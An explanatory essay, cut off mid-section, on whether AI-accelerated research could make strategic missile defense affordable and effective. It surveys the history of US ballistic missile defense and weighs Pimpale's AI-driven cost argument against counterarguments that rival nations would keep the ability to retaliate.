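# Whether AI-accelerated research could make strategic missile defense effective

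## How missile defense works and why earlier systems fell short

Strategic missile defense is the attempt to stop nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have ranges above 5,500 km, before they reach their targets. A ballistic missile's rocket motors burn only for the first few minutes, after which its payload coasts under gravity. The United States has worked on defenses against ICBMs since the 1950s. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the country has spent about $400 billion in 2020 dollars on ballistic missile defense. Most of that went toward stopping ICBMs, but nobody has yet shown that any of the resulting systems works against a realistic ICBM attack.

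Some writers now argue that artificial intelligence could make missile defense effective by speeding up research and cutting the cost of the hardware. Success would also affect deterrence between nuclear powers, which rests on the ability to retaliate. Each government holds back from striking first because it expects that enough of the other side's weapons would survive to destroy its own cities. An effective shield would weaken that expectation. The country that built it might simply be safer, or might feel freer to threaten others, and a rival that saw it coming would have reason to build more missiles, or other kinds of weapons, before the shield was ready. The American Physical Society points out that a defense against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but begins to affect the arms race at once.

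### One missile, from launch to impact

Suppose North Korea fires a single ICBM at a city in the continental United States. Its rocket motors burn for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. During this phase, the missile is at its most fragile and its bright exhaust plume is very hard to hide. It has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit stops them all. But an interceptor (a booster rocket carrying the device that destroys the target) typically has to start within about 500 km of the meeting point, reach 5 km/s or more, and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. Interceptors on ships or aircraft near North Korea might meet these requirements, but silos deep inside Russia or China are too far from any place where an American interceptor could safely wait.

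Pentagon researchers considered stationing interceptors in orbit in a 1960 survey of missile defense technology under the name Project Defender. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) recounts that they judged space-based interceptors the only promising way to reach a missile during its boost phase, but saw that the country would need many thousands of them because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Baucom was the historian of the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the Pentagon's missile defense programs, and his account is mostly sympathetic to them.

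The midcourse phase begins when the last motor stops. The warhead separates and coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This phase gives the defender the most time, enough for more than one attempt, and the target follows a predictable path. But the warhead is only about a meter long, and it travels with the spent final stage, bits of insulation and other debris, along with any decoys the attacker has packed. There is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so an aluminized plastic balloon follows the same path as a warhead and can look much like one to radar and infrared sensors. Telling the real warheads from everything else is called discrimination, and a defender who cannot do it must shoot at every object or guess. Nuclear explosions at high altitude can also disrupt the sensors, and the defender's own successful intercept might cause one.

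The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km, and it lasts less than a minute. Air resistance helps distinguish the warhead from light decoys by stripping them away, but only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor has to be based very close to the place it defends to reach the warhead in time. A terminal defense can therefore protect a metropolitan area or a military base, but covering a whole country would take a separate battery for every place worth attacking.

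### Hitting the target

Early designers assumed that they could not hit a warhead at all. They expected an interceptor to miss something moving that fast by one or two hundred feet, and so they gave it a nuclear warhead of its own, which only had to explode nearby. In July 1962 the Army fired its Nike-Zeus interceptor from Kwajalein, in the Pacific, at a warhead launched from California. The interceptor came within killing range, and that counted as the first intercept of an ICBM, as GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) records. (GAO is the audit office that works for the US Congress.)

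Project Defender's computer simulations had already suggested that a light interceptor with an infrared seeker could steer to within a foot or two of its target, close enough to ram it, so it would not need an explosive charge. A kilogram of any material moving at 7 km/s, about the speed of an ICBM warhead, has a kinetic energy of ½ × 7,000² joules, or 24.5 million joules. That is nearly six times the roughly 4.2 million joules released by a kilogram of TNT, and a head-on collision delivers more. Every American interceptor now assigned to ICBMs destroys its target by collision. The part that separates from the booster, finds the target and steers into it is called the kill vehicle.

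Replacing nuclear interceptors with kill vehicles meant that the defender no longer had to set off nuclear weapons over or near its own territory, but it made discrimination between warheads and decoys much more important. A nuclear interceptor can miss by many meters and still work, and in space its X-rays might disable several warheads at once. A kill vehicle fails if it misses the warhead by a meter or hits a decoy balloon instead.

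### Safeguard

The United States has fielded two defenses against ICBMs. The earlier one, Safeguard, grew out of the Johnson administration's 1967 plan to protect cities against a small Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch. People living near the proposed sites opposed having nuclear-armed interceptors there. In March 1969 President Nixon kept the components but changed the main purpose to defending the silos of the Minuteman ICBMs, the land-based part of the US retaliatory force. The Senate approved Safeguard that August, with the Vice President breaking a 50–50 tie.

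Safeguard had two layers. Spartan, a long-range interceptor, would attack warheads above the atmosphere. Sprint, a short-range interceptor with very high acceleration, would attack any that got through, after the air had begun to strip away the decoys. A large radar would detect the attack at long range, and a second, the Missile Site Radar, would then track the warheads and guide the interceptors.

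The second radar was the weak point because each site had only one. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010), a history based on the Nixon administration's papers, describes how the design came from the earlier city-defense plan, in which one such radar per site was tolerable because the expected Chinese attack was small. It was not tolerable against a larger Soviet attack on the silos. If a single warhead destroyed the radar, every interceptor at that site became useless. A nuclear explosion high overhead could also black out part of the sky for a radar with only one line of sight. The Army asked for two radars at each site and did not get them.

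The other difficulty was the number of attacking warheads. In 1969, Pentagon planners estimated that with a four-site system of 384 interceptors, 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles would survive if 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads arrived. If 2,000 arrived, the defense would absorb 300 to 400 and then be exhausted. One Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, told the White House in April 1970 that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little. The Nixon administration continued the program, partly because it wanted something to trade in arms talks with Moscow.

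By the time Safeguard was ready, agreements with the Soviet Union had cut the planned twelve sites to one, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, with 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints. The Soviet Union had meanwhile begun to deploy missiles with multiple warheads, each of which could strike a separate target. Ten missiles with ten warheads each would use up all 100 interceptors even if none missed.

The site's mission ended within five months of its becoming fully operational, though the Secretary of Defense had told the Army in 1973 to plan for reduced operations within a few years. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, dates full operation to 28 September 1975, while the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1977) gives 1 October. On 2 October the House of Representatives voted to deactivate the site. The Army formally ended the mission on 10 February 1976, removed the interceptors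 and kept the long-range radar for early warning. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, puts the cost at nearly $6 billion, or $21.5 billion in 1996 dollars, which is consistent with Spinardi's figure of more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

The engineering went strikingly well, which matters for the argument about AI. The Army finished within days of a completion date set four years earlier, and the main components passed their tests. Developing the same design faster would only have delivered an inadequate system sooner. Better and cheaper components might have helped more. In 1969 the Pentagon was already asking for an improved Sprint and a smaller, cheaper radar, because many small radars would have been far harder to knock out than one big one. These changes might have made a respectable defense of missile silos, where losing some is acceptable, but they would not have protected cities.

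### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan set a much larger goal, calling for research that might make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative the following year to pursue it, and critics called the program Star Wars. Much of its early reputation came from beam weapons, which would use lasers or streams of particles to reach a missile almost instantly. The program's managers soon concluded that these weapons were too immature and far too expensive for any defense in the near future. They still spent $5.2 billion on them, out of $30.4 billion for the whole program up to 1993, and the GAO found that some of that money went to projects the program then could not afford to finish. Managers spent $600 million on an experiment in tracking targets and pointing beams at them before canceling it.

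From about 1986, the emphasis moved to interceptors that would destroy their targets by colliding with them. The first complete design put these interceptors in orbit in groups, each inside a large "garage" satellite. The design was expensive, and a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and all the interceptors in it. The official cost estimate for the whole system, including its ground-based parts, fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion by November 1989. Redesign accounted for part of the drop, but smaller quantities and new cost-estimating models accounted for some of the rest, so it is hard to say how much cheaper the system had become.

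Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed replacing the garages, large satellites that each held several interceptors, with small interceptors orbiting singly, which would leave an attacker no large satellite worth shooting at. Each of these Brilliant Pebbles would have its own sensors and enough computing power to find and attack a missile without instructions from a central battle manager. Wood expected to build them largely from commercial electronics and thought mass production could bring the price down to $100,000 each. He considered about 7,000 a reasonable number, and at that price even 100,000 would cost only $10 billion.

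Brilliant Pebbles rested on much the same hope that people now place in AI, that clever, autonomous, mass-produced machines could replace a few elaborate ones. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair consider the space-based part of Golden Dome, the shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, to be more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles.

Two independent panels reviewed the Brilliant Pebbles concept in 1989. JASON, a group of prominent scientists who advise the government, found no obvious technological obstacle that would rule it out. The group did list problems that needed work, including the performance of off-the-shelf parts, the vulnerability of commercial electronics to nuclear explosions, and serious countermeasures (anything an attacker does to defeat a defense). The Defense Science Board reached a similar verdict. In a separate exercise that year, one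 team devised Soviet countermeasures and another answered them. The exercise concluded that Brilliant Pebbles would face the same countermeasures as every other space-based part of the program, with no special problems of its own, and recommended adding features to help the interceptors survive an attack.

The hardware was further behind. Wood had described an effective interceptor weighing 1.5 to 2.5 kg. The vehicle Livermore built for an October 1992 flight test weighed 30 kg and would have reached 2 km/s, whereas most of the studies assumed 6 km/s. The test was only meant to bring it within ten meters of its target, and the booster failed within a minute of liftoff. Other estimates from 1989 put the price of each interceptor at between $250,000 and $1 million, but these, like Wood's figure, were for a weapon nobody had yet built.

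Political decisions ended Brilliant Pebbles, a program to develop space-based interceptors, before engineers could establish whether it would work. As the Soviet Union weakened, President George H. W. Bush narrowed the goal of missile defense in January 1991 from stopping a massive attack to stopping a limited one. Later that year, Congress excluded space-based interceptors from the first planned deployment, and in 1992 it cut their research budget. Many members wanted to preserve the treaty that restricted missile defenses, and they saw no reason to hurry a weapon that the country would not need for more than a decade. In May 1993 the new Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, announced "the end of the Star Wars era". A Department of Defense audit the following spring recorded the decision to stop developing Brilliant Pebbles.

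Henry Cooper, the program's last director, later blamed congressional leaders for killing it. Baucom largely agrees, but also blames the Clinton administration's lack of interest. They have a point, since tests never settled whether Brilliant Pebbles could work. The favorable reviews of 1989 rested on analysis rather than flight tests, so the program is weak evidence for both supporters and critics of missile defense. It does show fairly clearly that early cost claims for a space-based defense deserve suspicion, particularly when they come from the designers.

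### The treaty, and the system that followed it

Congress was protecting the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one, with at most 100 interceptors. It also prohibited all mobile defenses, including those in orbit. The rationale was that if either side tried to protect its whole territory, the other would add enough missiles to be sure of getting through, leaving both poorer and no safer. With defenses capped, neither had to worry about losing its ability to retaliate. How much the treaty restrained offensive forces is open to dispute, because both sides kept adding warheads for years afterward.

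The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Its stated reason was the growing missile threat from what officials called rogue states, such as North Korea and Iran, which the treaty was not designed to address. It then built the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, the second of two defenses it has fielded against ICBMs and the only one that now protects the continental United States from them. The system has 44 interceptors, most of them at Fort Greely in Alaska and the rest at Vandenberg in California. Alaska is a sensible location because the shortest routes from northeast Asia to much of the United States pass nearby. Radars and other sensors track the attack, the interceptors climb to meet it in space, and each releases one kill vehicle that homes in on a warhead.

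The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system intercepts warheads only in the midcourse phase. No other layer thins out the attack during boost or catches warheads that get through near the target, so the whole defense depends on discrimination, the ability to tell warheads from decoys. The system is also small. If its operators fired four interceptors at each warhead to improve the odds, 44 interceptors would be enough for eleven warheads, or fewer if some were fired at convincing decoys.

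Opinions differ less on the quality of the present system than on whether a much better one is possible, and against whom. The American Physical Society rates the system's capability against North Korea as low and likely to stay low for 15 years. In the earlier, 2022 edition of its study, it allowed that the system might have some capability against a few missiles with simple countermeasures once enlarged with a planned new interceptor, as reported in *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants far larger defenses, but in its assessment of the field, *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, Peters (2026) also concedes that the present system may no longer suffice even against a rogue state.

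A 1999 US law committed the country to a defense against "limited" missile attack only. Congress removed the word "limited" in 2016, which allowed for defenses against the full Russian and Chinese missile forces.

### Three standards of effectiveness

People who disagree about missile defense often mean different things by "effective". The standard depends on what the warheads carry, how many there are, and what the defender hopes to achieve. In April 2024, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American defenses stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets and did little damage. The defense was a success by ordinary measures, but it would have been considered a failure if even one of those ten warheads had been nuclear and had struck a city.

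The *small-attack standard* asks whether a defense can stop a few North Korean missiles. The American Physical Society's study considered a single ICBM and ten launched almost together. Even against such a small attack, the defense can allow almost no failures. James Wells, one of the study's co-chairs, said that an effective system would have to leave Americans assured that millions of people would not die. If a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, and the chances are independent, it stops all ten only about one time in three. Independence is a generous assumption, because a decoy that works against one kill vehicle will probably work against the next.

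Under the *residual-strike standard*, the defense faces a major power retaliating with the weapons it has left after a first strike. If a country with 300 warheads on its ICBMs lost 270 of them in a surprise attack, a defense that 300 warheads would overwhelm might cope with the remaining 30, especially if damaged communications caused them to arrive in scattered groups. This standard bears most directly on deterrence, because a government that thought its rival could meet it might fear for its ability to retaliate, even though the same defense could never stop its full force. Submarines at sea complicate this calculation because their missiles would survive an attack on silos.

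The *full-attack standard*, which Reagan's speech implied, requires a defense to stop everything a major power can launch when its forces are intact and its countermeasures are ready. During the Cold War, each superpower deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads. Today's forces are smaller, but Peters cites Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 operational warheads in 2024 and will have over 1,000 by 2030. Leakage is the share of attacking warheads that get through. One percent leakage would be far better than any missile defense has achieved in war, but it would still let through ten of 1,000 warheads, and just one exploding over a major American city could kill a million people.

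## The case that AI-driven research could make a shield affordable

Among the writers who expect AI to make missile defense affordable, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has taken the idea furthest. He sets it out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, and in a longer essay that came before it, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

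Pimpale worries that a country with a large enough lead in AI could destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack and then shoot down whatever the rival managed to launch in reply. The attacker would have to find submarines, track mobile launchers and hit silos before their missiles launched, and would probably miss some of each. Missile defense would have to stop the surviving weapons, so Pimpale judges it by the residual-strike standard. He thinks defending against a major power's intact arsenal is probably implausible even with AI.

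### From cheaper engineering to cheaper interceptors

The argument starts from the claim that cost, not any law of nature, has been the obstacle. Pimpale points out that rockets, kill vehicles and the lasers he would use to help them have existed in some form since the Strategic Defense Initiative, but nobody had the money and factories to field them in large numbers. Safeguard partly supports him, since its components worked but it had far too few interceptors. However, when he says that price ended the program, he leaves out its vulnerable radar and the treaty limit.

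Strategists express the cost problem as a cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost to stop one more missile or warhead divided by the attacker's cost to add it. In Pimpale's illustration, the attacker adds a missile for $1 million and the defender needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, so the ratio is 10 and the defender runs out of money first. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the ratio would be 0.1, and adding missiles would become the losing strategy. But that would require interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, and Pimpale forecasts that military hardware in general will become ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, a tenfold drop in interceptor cost would only bring the ratio to 1.

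Pimpale expects prices to fall because skilled office work makes up so much of the cost of aerospace hardware. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and for tests to qualify the device for space, and the maker sells too few units to spread those costs thinly. Defense products carry extra costs of the same kind, because contractors must document everything and hire from a small pool of engineers with security clearances. An AI system would need clearance only once, however many copies were used. Pimpale also infers from the accounts of two rocket companies that about half of their spending, or more, goes on research and administration.

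AI would then take over most of this work. Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes systems that can do most programming and nearly all routine office work, run around the clock, and share what they know with one another. They need not be superintelligent (better than people at almost everything), and the forecast does not depend on progress in robotics. One engineer would direct many AI agents and do the jobs they could not, such as running experiments and meeting people. Pimpale is most confident that software work will be automated. He expects circuit design to follow and calls the automation of mechanical design more speculative.

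If both sides had the same AI, the attacker's new missiles would get cheaper along with the defender's interceptors. The argument works only if one country is well ahead. Pimpale says earlier arms races ended when they became too expensive for both sides, because their costs were roughly equal. If only the leader's costs fell, it could keep building while its rival ran out of money. Building more missiles, the obvious response to a defense, would then stop working after a few years. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China have both the AI industry and the military budget to attempt this. In his scenario, Russia is a possible target.

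### The shield in Pimpale's scenario

The ground-based layer would be a much larger version of today's Ground-based Midcourse Defense. One of its interceptors costs about $70 million, according to 2011 congressional testimony that Pimpale uses. He suspects that a company like SpaceX could build one for a quarter of that without AI, and he forecasts a cost of about $3 million with AI. Better contracting would therefore cut the cost fourfold, and AI would have to cut it nearly sixfold again. A silo costs about $21 million, and AI would do little to make manual labor and building materials cheaper. Pimpale suggests grouping the interceptors to spread the cost of construction across them.

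Each interceptor could also carry many small kill vehicles instead of one. A Pentagon program explored versions as light as 10 pounds, and dozens of them together would weigh no more than a single nuclear warhead. Pimpale thinks it highly likely that hundreds of such interceptors could defend against 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads in all. He would add lasers in orbit, mainly to help distinguish the warheads from decoys.

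The other main layer would revive Brilliant Pebbles, with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to attack missiles during their boost phase. (The later article mentions only "tens of thousands".) Pimpale puts the cost at about $20 billion, which he compares with an American defense budget of more than $800 billion a year. He assumes that each interceptor weighs 1,000 kg and that large reusable rockets will bring the price of reaching low orbit down to $100 per kilogram:

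100,000 interceptors × 1,000 kg × $100 per kg = $10 billion for launch

100,000 interceptors × $100,000 each = $10 billion for the hardware

Both prices are guesses about the future. Launch alone would cost $160 billion at the roughly $1,600 per kilogram that Pimpale gives for SpaceX's Falcon 9. For the hardware, he starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, equal to $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in 2026 dollars. He assumes that mass production and AI would cut this to between $50,000 and $200,000. His middle figure of $100,000 happens to match Lowell Wood's early hope for Brilliant Pebbles, but Pimpale assumes a far more believable weight.

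The constellation has to be so large because an attacker can launch a salvo of several missiles almost at once. Only nearby interceptors can reach a missile in time, and each can be used only once. Pimpale supposes that being sure of stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, in which case stopping ten from the same place would take 100,000. A submarine can launch about one missile a minute, which is too fast for the defender to find and sink it before it finishes.

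Pimpale's figures imply a much worse cost-exchange ratio than his illustration does. Each missile the attacker added to a salvo would force the defender to buy 10,000 more interceptors, which would cost $2 billion at $200,000 each in orbit. Even if the missile cost $100 million, the ratio would be 20 to 1. Another online essay on AI and deterrence, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, gives a lower requirement of just over 1,600 interceptors for a single North Korean missile. They would cost about $320 million, still more than three times the price of a $100 million missile. The ratio improves only if the attacker cannot choose to launch many missiles from one place. Pimpale argues that the first strike would already have destroyed most of the launchers, so the survivors would fire in ones and twos. He concedes that a rival might keep its submarines close together to overwhelm the defense,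 though this would make them easier to find.

The essay is unclear about how many warheads the shield would have to stop. Pimpale writes of a few dozen warheads in one place and a few dozen missiles in another, and most of these missiles carry several warheads. By his count, one submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, so a single missed submarine could launch 80 to 160 warheads. A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would be just large enough for a submarine with ten missiles, and the ground-based layer would have to stop most of what a fuller one fired.

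Pimpale estimates that once a country had a sufficient lead in AI, it would need two to five years to achieve a breakout, meaning the ability to disarm its rival. Building the missile defense would take three to five years, so two years seems too short for a plan that depends on it. He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the easiest to carry out, because most submarines are in port and mobile launchers are in their garrisons, but he admits that nobody could disguise a project of this size. A government that saw 100,000 interceptors going into orbit would presumably send its submarines to sea. He relies on the leading country's AI to develop a response to each countermeasure before the rival can produce the next.

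### Other writers on AI and the nuclear balance

Leopold Aschenbrenner described the idea a little before Pimpale did, in his essay *Situational Awareness*. The Free Press dates the essay to June 2024, just after OpenAI had fired him. Aschenbrenner expected machines smarter than people by the end of the decade, and thought a country with such machines might be able to disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He gave missile defense only a couple of sentences, writing that better sensors and targeting could improve it dramatically and that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

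Thousands of interceptors per missile would solve, or at least greatly reduce, the salvo problem. But Aschenbrenner reaches that number by assuming superintelligence and fully automated factories, and he gives no costs or quantities that a reader could check. Pimpale's scenario requires much less from AI, so it is more plausible and its calculations matter more.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib took up Aschenbrenner's claim in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They accept that a country with AGI could set the equivalent of millions of brilliant researchers to work on weapons, including directed energy weapons such as lasers. They are unsure whether this would break deterrence,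 because nuclear weapons are simple, scattered and hard to hack, and they warn against assuming that a sufficiently clever AI can do anything. They also suggest that a desperate government could get around a missile shield by threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which might cause a nuclear winter.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, are more worried about timing. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that defense planners have always assumed that science would advance at a fairly steady pace over the decades that a weapon is in service. AI has already upset that assumption in some fields. In the main competition for predicting protein shapes, accuracy on the hardest cases rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, it would have taken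 until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved a few years later. Generous, Cook and Pruet remark that ICBMs would make less sense if someone achieved the goals of the Strategic Defense Initiative. They do not predict that anyone will, and as of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

They also expect AI to help most with problems that are hard to solve but whose proposed answers are easy to check, because it then makes sense to let AI try thousands of unlikely ideas. They estimate that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers would take minutes and cost a few hundred dollars. Parts of missile defense may fit this description, such as the software that steers a kill vehicle, which can be tested in simulation, but a complete interceptor does not, because a convincing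 check requires a flight test.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* comes closest to Pimpale's view of what defense is for. It describes a shield on its own as too expensive, too easy to overwhelm and too slow to build, but says one might be good enough to intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. It still describes American success against China as improbable, because China could use its own AI industry to protect its forces. Russia, with almost no AI industry, would be more exposed. The case for an affordable shield is therefore stronger against rivals that are weak in AI than against China, the one country that Pimpale thinks could compete with the United States to build one.

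### How much research AI does in late 2026

AI already does a substantial part of the research at the companies that develop it. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI can complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

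Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got much less impressive results when it gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the output as it would a colleague's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. But they were improving quickly, as the best average had been 65 percent only a month earlier (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

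The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic estimated how much of the work AI leads under human supervision, while Epoch assessed whether finished work was usable without changes. A model can save a lot of labor and still need an expert to correct the last fifth of its output. Anthropic's estimate matters more for Pimpale's purposes, since he expects AI to assist engineers rather than replace them. But Epoch's results suggest that the remaining engineers would have plenty of checking to do, and checking is an expensive part of building something that must work the first time.

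Originality may be a harder limit. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. This result weakens Pimpale's argument less than Aschenbrenner's, because cheaper versions of known rockets and kill vehicles require a great deal of competent engineering but perhaps not much invention, whereas wholly new kinds of defense would require both.

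### From software to hardware

The best-supported premise is that AI can take over a large and growing share of work done on computers. Pimpale may have been too cautious about this. He wrote in 2026 that AI could complete one-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability, and he expected it to handle tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. The length of task that AI can manage has been doubling about every four months, according to figures from the evaluator METR cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, one hour would grow to 32 hours, or four working days, in 20 months.

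Pimpale extrapolates from software to electrical and mechanical engineering, arguing that AI's abilities have improved at similar rates in different fields. He acknowledges that current models are poor at visual tasks and often make mistakes about how physical objects behave. He attributes this to a shortage of training data, since people seldom write down what they know about handling objects, and expects AI companies to pay for more data once it is profitable. This is a reasonable guess, and better measurements are coming. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a new benchmark that includes hardware design and materials science. But none of the results from Anthropic, OpenAI or Epoch shows AI designing an interceptor or anything similar.

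The tenfold fall in price is an extrapolation too. Pimpale cites a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. Exposure indicates how much AI's abilities overlap with the work people do in an industry, not how much cheaper its products would become.

The premise that only the leader's costs would fall looks even weaker on present evidence. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. In cybersecurity, the best downloadable models now match the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*. Pimpale expects the gap to widen once governments treat AI research as a military secret and the leading country's AI speeds up its own development. He may be right, but a seven-month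 lead would end long before the leader finished a shield that takes at least three years to build.

Mass production is a physical engineering problem, and Pimpale calls it the largest technical uncertainty in his case for missile defense. Factory workers know much of what keeps a production line running from habit, and they have never written it down for an AI to learn. Building 100,000 interceptors of consistent quality would require that knowledge, as well as factories and launch sites, which design work can't replace. Once AI could produce designs faster than people could test them, better AI would no longer speed up development. Pimpale's main example of a large saving in rocketry is the Falcon 9, and he does not credit AI with any of that saving. The Falcon 9 reaches orbit at less than a quarter of the cost per kilogram of the Antares, a rocket made by the company that builds the boosters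 for today's interceptors.

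## The case that rivals would keep the ability to retaliate

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advanced AI. Winter-Levy studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani is a lawyer who worked on technology and national security at the White House. They argued this in an essay, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), and defended it at length in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

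They treat missile defense as one of three ways in which AI might let the leading country stop a rival from retaliating. The other two are destroying all of the rival's weapons in a single strike and disabling the networks that carry the order to fire back. They grant that AI could improve missile defense. Better software could predict a missile's path more accurately and shorten the time between detecting a launch and firing. Machine learning could combine data from many sensors to tell warheads from decoys, and new materials might make interceptors lighter, cheaper and more agile. Pimpale expects much the same improvements and disagrees with them mostly about what rivals would do in the meantime.

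Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect rivals to respond, and to have the easier job. A country can keep its ability to retaliate without having the best AI. It can hang nets over roads, build dummy missile trucks and drive the real ones faster, so that more missiles survive a first strike and the shield has to stop them. Rivals can also withhold data about their decoys, which is needed to train software to pick out their warheads. Russia and China both have strong reason to hide this data, and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

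Fast AI progress could change their minds. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says there could be periods in which a rival's forces are vulnerable if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries adapt. Both authors take seriously the possibility that AI research becomes fully automated and capabilities jump suddenly. That possibility looks less remote than it did when they published the essay in August 2025, given Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development a year later.

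Winter-Levy worries most about advances that a rival cannot see, such as AI that finds mobile missiles in data the United States already collects. By contrast, everyone would see the interceptors and radars of a large missile defense going up. Hidden progress could still help that defense, since a country that had secretly become better at finding missiles could destroy more of them before launch and have fewer left to intercept. Even with very fast progress, the two authors expect testing, military planning and bureaucracy to lag behind the technology, though they can't say by how long.

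### Limits of physics and limits of skill

Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that no AI can evade the laws of physics, though only some of the obstacles to missile defense are physical. Depth protects some nuclear command bunkers, which lie 700 meters down in solid rock and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so knowing exactly where they are does not help an attacker much. Boost-phase interception also has a physical limit. Better software cannot help an interceptor that is too far away to reach a missile before its motors stop.

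A limit of skill, by contrast, is a problem that physics allows us to solve but whose solution nobody has yet found or can afford. Examples include poor guidance software and much of the $70 million price of an interceptor. AI should help improve the software and lower the price.

Secrecy is harder to classify. If the available evidence fits five kinds of decoy equally well, no amount of reasoning can show which one a rival has packed, although a good designer might prepare for all five. Edward Geist, a scholar at RAND, has argued that some problems in carrying out a disarming strike may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy mentions this argument but is unsure whether he would make so strong a claim.

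Physicists who study missile defense give four general reasons for doubting that a shield would work. They usually assume that the rival's forces are intact and that its engineers are about as capable as the defender's. Pimpale's scenario changes both assumptions, since the defender is far ahead in AI and the rival retaliates with whatever survived a first strike.

### The defense must succeed almost every time

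Igor Moric's 2025 article *Dome of Delusion* supposes that an American defense stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. In a major attack, at least 60 Chinese or 150 Russian warheads would still hit the United States. Because each warhead is so destructive, a defense must be nearly perfect no matter how intelligent the defender is, although AI could make that standard easier to meet.

A smaller attack also makes it easier, but by less than one might hope. Suppose a government wants a 90 percent chance that nothing gets through, and that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. The required probability of stopping each warhead is then:

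300 warheads: 0.9^(1/300), or about 99.96 percent

30 warheads: 0.9^(1/30), or about 99.65 percent

The defense can fail ten times as often per warhead in the smaller attack, but it still has to be extremely reliable. According to Moric, the present ground-based interceptors succeed in 56 percent of scripted tests. Firing seven at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to 99.7 percent (1 − 0.44⁷), so 210 interceptors could in principle stop 30 warheads. Pimpale's plan to build hundreds of cheap interceptors is attractive for this reason. But the calculation again assumes that the misses are independent, and decoys make that doubtful.

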